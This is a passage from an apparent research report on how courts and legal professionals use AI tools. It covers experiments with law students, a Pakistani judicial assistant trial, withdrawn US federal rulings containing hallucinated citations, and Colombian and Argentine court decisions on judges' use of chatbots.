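In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) randomly assigned criminal justice undergraduates to read either an excerpt from a real court decision or an AI-generated summary of it, then asked both groups the same questions. Students who had only the summary could not answer correctly or fully, because it did not capture the nuances of the case. The students were not lawyers, however, and might also have answered poorly from a good summary written by a person.

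### Errors that remain in finished work

Other researchers have measured the quality of finished legal work, which shows how many errors remain after a person has had a chance to correct the model. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that uses retrieval. According to LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), the study had 127 students and six tasks, and both tools substantially improved the quality of the work on four of the tasks. Productivity rose on five of the six, by 50% to 130% where the gain was statistically significant.

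The 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students who used o1-preview handed in work with deeper analysis but also some hallucinations, while those who used Vincent AI handed in about as many hallucinations as students without AI. Both tools date from 2024. The Vincent AI result is encouraging for retrieval, but it does not show what share of the errors students caught. Vincent AI may have produced few false statements, or it may have produced many that the students removed. Finding out would require comparing each model's raw output with what the students handed in.

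Those results were better than earlier ones with GPT-4. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. In the exam experiments in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), help from GPT-4 improved answers to simple multiple-choice questions but not to complex essay questions, and the best students did worse with it.

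A more recent trial found a similar pattern when students used AI to revise their work. Four Minnesota law professors, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, had about 100 upper-level students write a memo on an unfamiliar rule of property law. *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a Midwest Frontier AI blog post by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the design. Every student had the same five sources and up to 75 minutes, and half could use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both groups then answered questions on the rule and wrote a second memo applying it to a client's problem, without AI. Finally, both had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

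Students who used AI for the first memo wrote memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and they still did better when they had to apply the rule without it. The professors had expected early use of AI to weaken students' understanding, but it did not. In the revision, weak drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse after students accepted Gemini's changes, even though these students knew the problem well.

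All the relevant law was in the five sources, so that trial did not test whether people notice when the tool fails to find a case.

Practising lawyers do not reliably check whether a cited case exists, though this is the easiest check to make. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations, although some came from people without a lawyer. Wrong reasoning is harder to spot. In the Polish exam study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, the models' factual correctness averaged 72%, while the accuracy of their legal reasoning was below 40%. A reviewer who found a few facts to be true could easily conclude that the rest was sound. The board members who graded the answers did find what they called "cardinal errors", but their job was to look for faults. They worried that the models' "deceptive fluency" would mislead less experienced lawyers.

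### What is known about judges

Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports a Northwestern University survey of 112 U.S. federal judges in which more than 60% said they had used at least one of a set of popular AI tools in their judicial work. That figure includes any judge who has tried a tool even once, and it does not measure how closely judges check the output.

The one large experiment with judges took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judicial academy to build an assistant called JudgeGPT. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and retrieves passages from about 128,000 judgments and 943 statutes. Judges can open these sources from footnotes in its answers. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups: 1,197 received the assistant and six 90-minute lectures on how to use it, 180 received the assistant and a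 general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course.

Courts resolved more cases when more of their judges were in the first group to receive the assistant and targeted training. Where those judges made up about a fifth of the bench, the increase was roughly 6%. The rate of appeals changed by less than 1%. It may have fallen slightly, but the decrease was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections.

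Appeals are a poor measure of whether judges caught the tool's errors, because someone has to notice a mistake before appealing over it. The researchers could count only appeals within the same courts, up to about nine months after the first training, and reversals by the High Courts may take several years to appear. The researchers also had a GPT model compare each judge's opinions from before and after the training for clarity, use of the facts and legal reasoning. The model rated the later opinions higher in 59% of comparisons for judges with the assistant and targeted training, against 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other. But an opinion can be clear and well reasoned and still describe a precedent wrongly. None of the trial's outcomes measures how often JudgeGPT made false statements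 or how often judges noticed them.

In the chat logs, judges asked for information about law or procedure in nearly 60% of prompts. In about a fifth, they had already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, they asked the assistant to work out the right decision, supply the reasoning, or write an opinion or order with little input from them. A judge who leaves the reasoning to the assistant may have no view of her own to check its answer against.

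Even experienced judges are open to suggestion. *Invisible judgments*, published by Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, cites a study which found that anchoring (the pull of the first figure or answer a person sees) and framing influenced the decisions of 167 federal magistrate judges. The study did not involve AI, but it is a reason to doubt that judges can disregard a summary once they have read it.

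### How many errors survive in a batch of summaries

A reviewer who catches most errors can still let one through when there are many summaries to check. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a clerk must approve 40 summaries, that each has an 8% chance of being materially wrong, and that she catches 60% of the errors. The chance that a given summary is wrong and gets past her is

0.08 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.032, or 3.2%.

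If the errors occur independently, the chance that at least one survives among the 40 is

1 − (1 − 0.032)^40 = 73%.

If she catches 95% of the errors, the same calculation gives 15%. The table also shows the result for three summaries, the number of precedents a ruling might depend on.

| Share of errors caught | Errors expected to remain in 40 summaries | Chance that at least one remains in 40 | Chance that at least one remains in three |
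|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3 | 73% | 9% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 48% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 15% | 1% |

None of these rates was measured. A real reviewer would catch reversed outcomes more often than dropped conditions, so a single catch rate doesn't show how often reviewers miss the errors that matter most here. The calculation also leaves out cases missing from the list.

A second reviewer who also catches 60% of errors would cut the 73% to 40% if the two reviewers missed errors independently. They probably would not, because both are likely to miss the same footnote.

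The clerk does better if she concentrates on the three decisive precedents. Checking all 40 opinions at ten minutes each takes nearly seven hours, and she will be tempted to skim. If she instead spends half an hour on each of the three and catches 95% of the errors in their summaries, the chance that one of those summaries is still wrong is about 1%. She then treats the other 37 summaries as unverified, and the judge does not rely on them.

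### Green's argument against oversight policies

Rules on AI in government often rely on a human reviewer to find the errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that people are unable to do the oversight required. Green argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools, because officials can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard without fixing the tool. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight.

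The argument also applies to courts. Suppose a court buys a summarising tool that often drops conditions, and requires judges to review every summary. The requirement makes the purchase look safe. When a wrong summary reaches a judgment, the judge who signed it is blamed, and nobody asks why the court bought the tool. Green told the Financial Times in 2025, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Green*, that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Surveys of workers in general suggest that many skip checking anyway. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one in which 66% of employees said they trusted a model's output without checking it.

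*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives Green some broader support. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Because the comparison is with whichever did better, this does not show that AI made people worse than they were unaided. MIT Sloan adds that combinations were most likely to succeed when people alone outperformed AI alone, and in creating content. Few of the experiments can have involved modern language models, because the publication period ended seven months after ChatGPT's release.

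The finding also suggests that more human intervention may not always be safer. A clerk may introduce errors when she overrides a tool that is better than she is at a task. In the Los Angeles trial, students using the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the differences were not statistically significant.

One defence of human review against Green's criticism is that case-law summaries are easier to check than the output of many government algorithms. A reviewer can compare a summary of *Carpenter* with the opinion, whereas a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending has no source text, and the reviewer may not learn for years whether it was right. The Los Angeles trial supports this defence for narrow factual questions when the evidence is one click away. The defence is weaker for cases the tool leaves out.

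Another reply is that unaided people make errors too. The Los Angeles audit included a random sample of requests for default judgment. Six had defects that should have blocked judgment, but the court rejected none of the sampled requests over the requirements in the audit. Refusing to use AI would have left those errors in place. A court should compare assisted review with its current review, at four minutes per case, rather than with an ideal reader. This is a good argument for tested tools, but it does not justify buying an untested one and relying on judges to catch its errors.

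Judges also cannot hand the decision to the tool, so some human review will happen regardless of Green's critique, but this does not establish how effective that review is. None of these replies removes the need for the evidence Green demands. A court can provide it by measuring how many errors its own reviewers catch.

### Reading the source first and other remedies

If a judge read the opinion and wrote down the holding before opening the summary, she would have something to compare the summary with and would be less exposed to anchoring. Some judges already work in roughly this order. Minnesota Lawyer reports that, in areas he knows well, Judge Rodriguez of the federal court for the Western District of Texas sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case. Schlegel, in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, advises judges to review the record and work through the hard questions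 before turning to AI, and to start with issues where they already know the answer. The English appeal judge Colin Birss did something similar when he asked ChatGPT about an area of law he knew.

This advice comes from experience, and nobody appears to have tested the order of reading with judges. The closest test is the Minnesota trial, which used students and had mixed results. Students who had first worked out their own analysis still let Gemini weaken some good drafts. They also had a 20-minute limit and instructions to revise. When a summary differs from the reading a judge has already written down, the safest rule is for her to go back to the opinion and leave her text unchanged until she finds the passage that settles the point.

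Because reading first takes time, it suits the few precedents that decide a case better than a list of 40 search results.

Links to exact passages have better experimental support. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and others in which explanations that let people check the evidence made them less likely to do so. They also describe a trial in which 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. Highlighting passages in the complaint cut review time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while summaries on their own improved neither speed nor quality. A court should therefore prefer a tool that links the judge to the relevant passage in an opinion over one that explains its answer at length.

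A link can still mislead if it takes the reader to a passage that seems to confirm an overbroad summary. For *Carpenter*, the link would need to open the whole paragraph with its footnote. Builders could also add a link to the passage most likely to limit the rule, though the model might pick the wrong one.

There is little evidence that warnings help reviewers find errors. The targeted lectures in Pakistan warned judges about invented citations and had them practise checking answers against the sources. Judges who attended used the assistant more for summarising and improving text than judges who had the assistant but only the general course, and less for open-ended legal questions, where false answers are more likely. It is unknown whether the lectures also made judges better at spotting wrong answers, and summarising judgments carries its own risks.

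More time probably helps, though no trial has isolated its effect. The averages reported from Los Angeles work out at just under six minutes for all seven requirements without the AI assistant and a little over four minutes with it. Both exceed the court's current four minutes. The research assistants who prepared the answer key averaged 14 minutes per case, and the researchers still used three for each file because the research assistants did not always agree. If a court raises clerks' quotas as soon as it introduces a tool, the clerks lose time they might have used to find its mistakes.

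A court could measure what share of errors reviewers catch by planting some in the summaries. Someone who knows the law would alter a few summaries, mix them in with the rest and record how many the reviewers catch, then remove the altered summaries before a judge relies on the batch. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 60%, though with such a small sample the true rate could be from about 40% to 80%. If they also find six genuine errors, the batch probably contained about 10 (6 / 0.60), so about four remain.

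That estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A missing time limit is a fairer test than an invented case name, which is too easy to spot. To test for omissions, the court has to delete a controlling case from the list and see whether any reviewer searches for it.

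## Two United States federal rulings withdrawn in 2025

On July 23, 2025, two federal trial judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors in them. In October each judge acknowledged that someone in his chambers (a judge's office and staff) had used generative AI. The judges' letters and the dockets (the courts' public lists of filings and orders) show how AI errors got past working courts, which the experiments with law students could not show.

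### The CorMedix opinion

Shareholders of CorMedix, a New Jersey drug company, accuse it of misleading investors about the factory that made DefenCath, its antimicrobial solution for catheters. CorMedix asked Judge Julien Xavier Neals to dismiss the suit at the outset. To survive such a motion in a securities fraud case, shareholders must allege facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, meaning that the defendants knew they were misleading investors or were reckless about it. Judges look to earlier rulings to decide whether an inference is strong enough, so it matters whether those courts let the shareholders' cases continue.

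Neals denied the motion on June 30. On July 22 Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, sent him a letter about errors in the opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025) reproduces part of the letter and the order Neals issued the next day. Neals told the clerk of court to remove the opinion from the docket and explained only that it was "entered in error".

ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* draws on the letter to describe the worst errors, which concerned three real cases. According to the June opinion, the court in *Dang v. Amarin* (2024) had applied the "core operations doctrine", which lets a court presume that executives knew about problems with a company's main products. That court actually rejected the shareholders' arguments under the doctrine and dismissed their complaint. The June opinion cited *In re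 Intelligroup* (2007) as holding that executives made actionable misstatements when they signed certifications despite knowing of serious failures in the company's internal controls. That court also dismissed the suit, and it declined to infer knowledge from the certifications. The June opinion cited *Stichting v. Verizon* as finding scienter because executives had access to internal emails and memos, but the court in that case granted the motion to dismiss and did not discuss emails or memos in its opinion.

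A clerk who looked up *Dang* or *Intelligroup* would have found a real securities ruling from Neals's own district court, so checking only that the cases existed would not have revealed the errors. The June opinion cited *Stichting* as a 2021 New York decision, while Lichtman's letter suggested that Neals may have meant a 2025 New Jersey one. A clerk could easily have corrected the court and year and still left the false outcome in place. Finding these errors required opening each decision to see who won, which makes the opinion a harder test of review than a Quebec decision that cited non-existent cases.

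All three errors favoured the shareholders, who defeated the motion to dismiss. It would explain the pattern if the intern had asked ChatGPT for cases that supported denying the motion, but Neals did not disclose the prompts in his letter. None of the three decisions bound him, because one district judge's rulings do not bind another, but in all three the court had actually dismissed claims like the one he allowed.

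The opinion stayed on the docket for 23 days. In that time, shareholders suing another drug company submitted it to their court as supplemental authority. The company's lawyers pointed out some of the errors, and the shareholders' lawyers said they would withdraw it. Lichtman mentions in the letter that lawyers had already raised the errors in a suit against Outlook Therapeutics, apparently the same case. So lawyers in a different lawsuit, who had good reason to attack the opinion, may have been the first to catch the mistakes.

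Neals issued a replacement on August 19 and again denied the motion. In a footnote, Neals (2025) acknowledged that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but he did not mention the errors or AI. Grassley (2025), the Republican senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrongly complained in a letter to Neals that the new opinion did not refer to the old one. The new opinion cites *Stichting* correctly, as a 2025 New Jersey decision, and for a rule that makes the shareholders' task harder because it requires circumstantial evidence of recklessness to be especially strong. It also cites other decisions to support the core operations argument and adds that the doctrine cannot establish scienter by itself.

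### The Mississippi restraining order

On July 20, Judge Henry T. Wingate issued a temporary restraining order (a short-term emergency order) that stopped Mississippi from enforcing a law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. Both sides noticed mistakes in the order, according to the Clarke County Tribune. Two days later the state attorney general's office, after consulting the plaintiffs, asked Wingate to clarify or correct it.

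Wingate granted that request on July 23 in a short docket entry that ended "NO FURTHER WRITTEN ORDER SHALL FOLLOW." He replaced the original order with a corrected one and removed the original from the public docket. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* describes the new version as backdated. The state then asked him to restore the original and explain what had happened. On August 1 he refused, calling the mistakes "clerical" and adding, "No further explanation is warranted."

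In a letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) compared this with the treatment of a lawyer in another case assigned to the judge. The lawyer had filed a brief citing non-existent authorities, and the court made him explain under oath how that happened and how he would keep it from happening again.

Wingate (2025) replied on October 21 that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information on the docket. He wrote that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not an error in legal reasoning or in the result. The word understates the error, because a judge grants a restraining order on evidence, and this order referred to declarations (written statements of evidence) from four people who do not appear anywhere in the case.

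Perplexity told a reporter that its tool had been "1.84% inaccurate" that day and that users should check its work, according to FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*. The company did not explain what it had measured, and a court can learn very little from a general accuracy figure about summaries of its own docket.

The table lists each error that the lawyers and Grassley identified and the source a reviewer would have needed to open to find it.

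| Error | Ruling | Where a reviewer would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of a real case reversed (three cases) | New Jersey | The cited decision |
| Quotation that the cited decision does not contain (five listed) | New Jersey | The cited decision |
| Wrong court and year for a real case | New Jersey | A case-law database |
| Statement attributed to the defendants that nobody alleged they made (two) | New Jersey | The sources cited for it |
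| Plaintiffs and defendants who are not parties | Mississippi | The docket |
| Misquoted statute | Mississippi | The statute |
| Factual claims without support in the record | Mississippi | The record |
| Declarations from four people who do not appear in the case | Mississippi | The record |

The Mississippi errors on this list concern facts and statutory text, not precedents. But Grassley also referred to "citation" errors in general terms, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* states that both rulings included made-up citations.

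### The claim that staff issued unreviewed drafts

Both judges gave the same main explanation, that the ruling was an early draft that had skipped their chambers' normal review and should never have reached the docket. Every draft normally goes through several levels of review, including a cite-checking tool whose results law clerks verify. Neals (2025) wrote in his letter of October 20 that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Chambers policy and the intern's law school both forbade this.

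The explanation is plausible because the errors are so obvious. The Mississippi order named four people who do not appear in the case. Anyone who compared it with the list of parties would have noticed the problem, and it is hard to believe that several reviewers all missed it.

Grassley had asked each judge to describe the review performed "by you" as well as by staff, but neither wrote whether he had read the ruling before it was issued under his name, or who had sent it to the docket. Either judge may have read his ruling and missed the errors, in which case the last stage of review failed. Otherwise, his chambers could issue a ruling he had not read, which is a bigger problem than an intern's use of ChatGPT.

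It is also odd that the New Jersey draft stayed up for 23 days. If the chambers had still been working on the real opinion, somebody would presumably have noticed that the court had already decided the motion. Wingate described two failures as one. He blamed the posting of a draft "instead of a final one", which suggests that someone picked the wrong file, and also a failure to put the draft through final review, which suggests that no finished version existed.

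The second letter adds less support to the account than it seems to, because it is not independent of the first. The letters went to the same official a day apart, and several sentences are nearly identical, including "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." The judges may have had the same help drafting them. The similarity does not make the account false.

If the account is true, nobody applied the chambers' usual review to these drafts, so the two incidents provide no evidence of how well that review works. They do show that a draft can be released without it. Neither judge described a new control on who can send a ruling to the docket. A court could close this gap fairly easily by having the clerk's office refuse any opinion that arrives without the judge's recorded approval.

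### What the new procedures would catch

Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI in research and drafting with a written one for all clerks and interns, and wrote that he had strengthened his multi-level review. Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft before it reaches him, and his staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The table compares these measures with the checks for existence, support, completeness and status.

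| Check | Neals: written ban, multi-level review | Wingate: second clerk, printed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The cite-checking tool should flag an invented case. | Nobody can print a case that does not exist. |
| Support | A reviewer has to open each decision, and Neals did not specify that anyone must. | The second clerk has the text at hand but still has to read it. |
| Completeness | The ban removes one source of omissions, but Neals described no search for missing cases. | A careful reader can find a dropped condition in the printed text. An omitted case is not in the pile. |
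| Status | A citator may flag a later decision, which someone then has to read. | A printed opinion does not contain the decisions that came after it. |

Of the two measures, Wingate's printing rule is better for checking precedents, because it puts the source in front of the reviewer. It would probably have exposed all three reversed outcomes in the New Jersey opinion. For checking quotations, paper is worse than an electronic copy, which a clerk can search for a sentence in seconds. The rule also would not have caught the errors on the Mississippi list, because printed cases would not have shown that the order misquoted the statute or named the wrong parties. Only the second clerk could find those errors, by comparing the draft with the statute and the record.

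A written ban is easier to enforce than a spoken one, but the intern had already broken two policies. Neals's ban also does not address errors made by AI in research tools. In a footnote to his letter, he distinguished generative AI used for drafting from ordinary research tools, in which AI features are now unavoidable, and noted that his cite-checking tool also uses AI. The Westlaw and Lexis products that reversed holdings in the 2024 tests were research tools of this kind.

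Neither judge's measures would reliably catch an omitted authority. If the intern's research had omitted *Dang* instead of misreporting it, a second clerk would have had no reason to print that case.

The parties' briefs will not always fill that gap. The parties filed the last brief on the CorMedix motion on August 21, 2024, before the 2025 decision in *Stichting*, so the judge would have learned of that case only from a party's later notice or his own chambers' research. To find such cases, the second clerk would have to run a new search on the legal question before seeing the draft's list of authorities. Wingate called the second review "independent" but did not say that it includes a search.

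The Volokh Conspiracy doubts that judges who delegate much of their work to clerks will run these checks. It advises anyone who loses a ruling to check it for hallucinations, since this costs less than an appeal. Lawyers found the errors in both cases, but the advice puts the cost of the court's mistake on the losing side, and a person without a lawyer may not have access to a case-law database.

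### Federal guidance and the Sedona guidelines

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent interim guidance on AI to all federal judges and staff on July 31, eight days after the two withdrawals. The courts declined to release the text, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). The best public account of it is a letter to Grassley from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). The guidance cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and recommends "extreme caution" with novel legal questions. It also recommends that users independently verify everything an AI tool produces and consider whether to disclose its use. It encourages courts to define the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

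These are recommendations, and "verify" in the letter's summary could mean anything from confirming that a case exists to repeating the whole search. A chambers that only confirmed that cases existed could therefore believe it had complied. The Administrative Office also told Grassley that it does not systematically track incidents in which judges have responded to suspected AI use in court filings.

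Grassley called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" policies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. No permanent national policy appears to have replaced the interim guidance. In June 2026, Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* reported, citing Texas federal judge Xavier Rodriguez, that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy.

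Judges already had more specific advice before either incident. In February 2025 the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, published *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, a set of guidelines by five judges and a professor of law and computer science (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025). They speak for themselves, not for Sedona or the American Bar Association, whose task force brought them together. They accept AI for legal research if its makers trained the tool on "a comprehensive collection of reputable legal authorities". A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is unlikely to meet that condition. They also accept AI for searching and summarising briefs and pleadings, which is close to what Wingate's clerk was doing, so under these guidelines the clerk's mistake was mainly the lack of checking.

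Dixon and colleagues require a person to verify every output. They warn of automation bias and of confirmation bias, in which users accept a result because it agrees with what they already think. They also suggest that judges may use AI to check whether the parties' filings have "omitted relevant legal authority". A chambers could run the same check on its own drafts and might find a relevant case the draft had missed, which printed copies of the cited decisions could not reveal. The guidelines do not describe this use or explain how to verify a summary of a holding.

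### How judges use AI, and the argument over bans

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Northwestern survey in which more than 60% of judges reported having used an AI tool at work. The survey went to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 answered. Legal research, the kind of work that went wrong in New Jersey, was the most common use, both for judges (30%) and for others in their chambers (about 40%). Only 22% of judges used any of the tools weekly or daily. Westlaw's AI research products were the most popular, with 38% of judges having tried them, compared with 29% for ChatGPT.

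Jaitley and colleagues point out that the survey probably understates use by staff, because judges may not know what their clerks do. Several respondents wrote that they did not know. The response rate was 22%, so the figures are rough, and judges who answered two months after the letters came out may have been reluctant to admit use.

A third of the judges permitted AI in chambers, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it and 24% had no official policy. These categories are loose, since one judge who chose "formally prohibited" lets clerks use AI for research in Westlaw. Another prohibited it for research and decisions after clerks had tried a Westlaw product. A third respondent described a clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write a memo she had just finished herself. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake. One judge would like to use the Lexis or Westlaw tools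 because "I can trust them to find real cases". That reason is fair, but it covers only whether the cases exist.

Some judges and scholars think Neals drew the wrong lesson. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California and one of the writers of the Sedona guidelines, told Bloomberg Government that courts should "run towards technology, not away from it". She pointed out that students now arrive in chambers having learned to write with generative AI and may assume it is allowed. David Kemp, who teaches the subject at Rutgers Law School, called bans on interns' use of AI a "knee-jerk reaction" and would rather teach students when to avoid it.

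Rodriguez estimates how much delay bans on AI can cause. After writing a 130-page ruling without AI, he had an AI tool draft its findings of fact from public court documents, and he believes this could have given the parties an answer in two months instead of ten. His estimate is based on one case and concerns facts in the record, not precedents. Rodriguez also helped write both the Sedona guidelines and the survey report, so fewer judges may be arguing publicly for AI in federal courts than the number of publications suggests.

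The two withdrawn rulings give the critics of bans some support. Neals had a ban and Wingate mentioned none, yet a flawed draft reached the docket in both courts. A ban can also make review harder, because a clerk who breaks it has a reason to hide it, and a reviewer who thinks a person did the research may check it less closely. But a ban does keep chatbot errors out of drafts when staff obey it, and the alternative depends on training that most judges have not had. In the survey, 61% said their court administration had offered no training or that they were not sure.

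Although Rodriguez is enthusiastic about AI, he requires his staff to clear every new tool with him and check all AI-generated content in Westlaw or Lexis. A chambers that permits AI could also require clerks to mark each case and passage that came from it, so the reviewer knows which decisions to open first and where to run a second search.

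## Courts in Colombia, Argentina and South Africa on judges' use of chatbots

The two American judges withdrew their own rulings, so no higher court had to decide whether a judge had really made them. Courts in Colombia and Argentina have faced that question about rulings judges wrote partly with chatbots, and a South African judge has proposed a distinction that helps answer it.

### A Colombian health-care ruling

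In Cartagena, the mother of a boy with autism asked his health insurer to stop charging fees for his therapies and to pay for transport. When it did not waive the fees, she brought a *tutela*, a fast court action that protects fundamental rights. A municipal judge ruled for her in December 2022 because she could not afford the costs. The insurer appealed, and on January 30, 2023 a circuit judge upheld the ruling.

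The circuit judge explained his decision in the usual way, then said he would use AI to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted". He put four questions to the free version of ChatGPT and copied the questions and answers into the ruling. He asked whether an autistic child is exempt from the fees, whether courts should grant a tutela in such cases, whether the fees are a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court's case law had favoured claimants in similar cases. The answers broadly agreed with his decision.

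Neither side objected to the judge's use of ChatGPT. Colombia's Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) reviewed the case because two of its justices and the national ombudsman pressed for it, and the Court itself raised the question of due process. In August 2024, it held in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) that the family had not lost their right to a "natural judge", meaning one whom the law appoints in advance to hear the case.

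The Court relied mainly on the order of the ruling's sections. The judge had stated his conclusion, listed the constitutional provisions, and described a precedent, T-674 of 2016, about another child with autism whose family could not pay. He applied these to the boy's case and only then used ChatGPT. He testified under oath that he had already decided by that point and had searched for case law in an online database. The Court accepted this and held his ruling valid.

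It was much more critical of how he had handled the answers. He wrote in his ruling that he had corroborated ChatGPT's information, yet ChatGPT had attributed the exemption to Law 1753 of 2015, a national development plan that does not regulate it. The answer about case law named no decision to look up. It also left out a condition in T-674 that courts must check that the family really cannot pay, although the judge himself quoted the passage containing that condition.

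The Court also found his disclosure incomplete, although he had printed every question and answer. In March 2024 its staff questioned ChatGPT and found that the answers changed depending on whether they said a judge or a student was asking. A reader therefore needs the context and instructions the judge typed in, as well as the question, to assess an answer.

The Court found that the judge had decided the case himself but had not properly reviewed the chatbot's output. His ruling stood because the result did not depend on that output. If the fourth answer had been his only source on precedent, the same careless check would have put the result in doubt.

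### The criteria in T-323 and the guidelines it ordered

T-323 sets out 12 criteria for courts that use AI. Transparency requires a judge to show what he used AI for and where its results appear in the ruling, so that the parties can contest them. Responsibility requires him to be trained, to justify using the tool, and to verify its output. "Non-substitution of human rationality" rules out using AI to interpret the facts, weigh the evidence, give the reasons or decide the case. Under "seriousness and verification", the judge must strictly scrutinise the tool's sources, limits and failings. "Human control" means that people must always be able to examine rulings made with AI, and that human authorities must decide any appeal. The other seven criteria are privacy, risk prevention, equality, ethical regulation, good practice, continuous monitoring and suitability.

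In its most useful guidance on case law, the Corte Constitucional gave the example of a judge who may ask a general-purpose chatbot which sources to consult on the health rights of autistic children, provided he treats the answer as risky, but may not ask it how to resolve the case. By that standard, the circuit judge should not have asked whether courts should grant such a tutela. The standard is harder to apply to his question about whether earlier rulings favoured claimants, because answering this apparently factual question requires deciding which cases are similar, which is legal reasoning. T-323 also permits judges to use AI to correct and summarise texts, but if an AI summary omits a condition, the AI has done part of the judge's interpretation.

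Some of the requirements are hard to meet. Judges should avoid "black box" systems, whose internal processing nobody can follow, and should make sure that a tool was trained on enough recent data relevant to Colombia. A judge who uses ChatGPT can do neither, yet the Court called a ban on AI naive. It also worried that judges could end up with more work than before if they search with a tool and then verify everything it returns.

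The Court extended the judgment's effect beyond the parties to the case. It ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the council that administers Colombia's courts, to publish guidelines on generative AI within four months of being notified, and to send T-323 to every court. The guidelines had to state, at a minimum, that AI cannot replace the judge's reasoning about facts, evidence and outcome. In October 2024 the council sent all judicial staff a link to the judgment and a plain-language guide (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024). This circular carried out the order to publicise the judgment, which was separate from the order to publish guidelines. The council explains that it based the guide on the text of T-323, so the guide did not give courts a new method of checking.

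### An annulled conviction in Argentina

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, convicted a man of stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars from a flat and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. On appeal, the man's lawyer challenged the two main pieces of evidence, a police officer's report on footage from nearby security cameras and an expert's comparison of that footage with photographs of the accused and his car. Point IV of the judgment had rejected these objections. Just above its heading, the appeal judges found a line that translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

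On October 15, 2025, the three judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel unanimously annulled the conviction in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025) on a ground neither side had raised.

They found that nobody could tell whether a chatbot had decided the point, because the trial judge had not disclosed which tool he used or what he asked it. He might have had it tidy up his own reasoning or supply the reasoning for him. The tool had also removed the citations, so the parties could not check his sources. Judge Dal Verme looked for an independent explanation in the record of the spoken verdict, but there the trial judge had only announced that the evidence was valid. Dal Verme concluded that reasons of unknown origin could not support a conviction.

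Judge Zacchino did not think the stray line was enough by itself, because the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, allows judges to use generative AI. Its *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) require trained professionals to review every output before it enters a case and forbid judges to delegate decisions. The passages the chamber quotes do not expressly require disclosure, but Judge Estefanía derived a duty to disclose from the principles of transparency and supervision.

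Point IV itself contained better evidence of poor review. It describes the video evidence as "presented and reproduced", but the prosecution never played it at the trial, as Zacchino noted in a footnote. A judge who had sat through the trial should have caught this on a careful reading. Estefanía noticed that the closing paragraph refers to the judge's assessment of the evidence as already complete, as if he had weighed the two items before ruling on whether they were valid.

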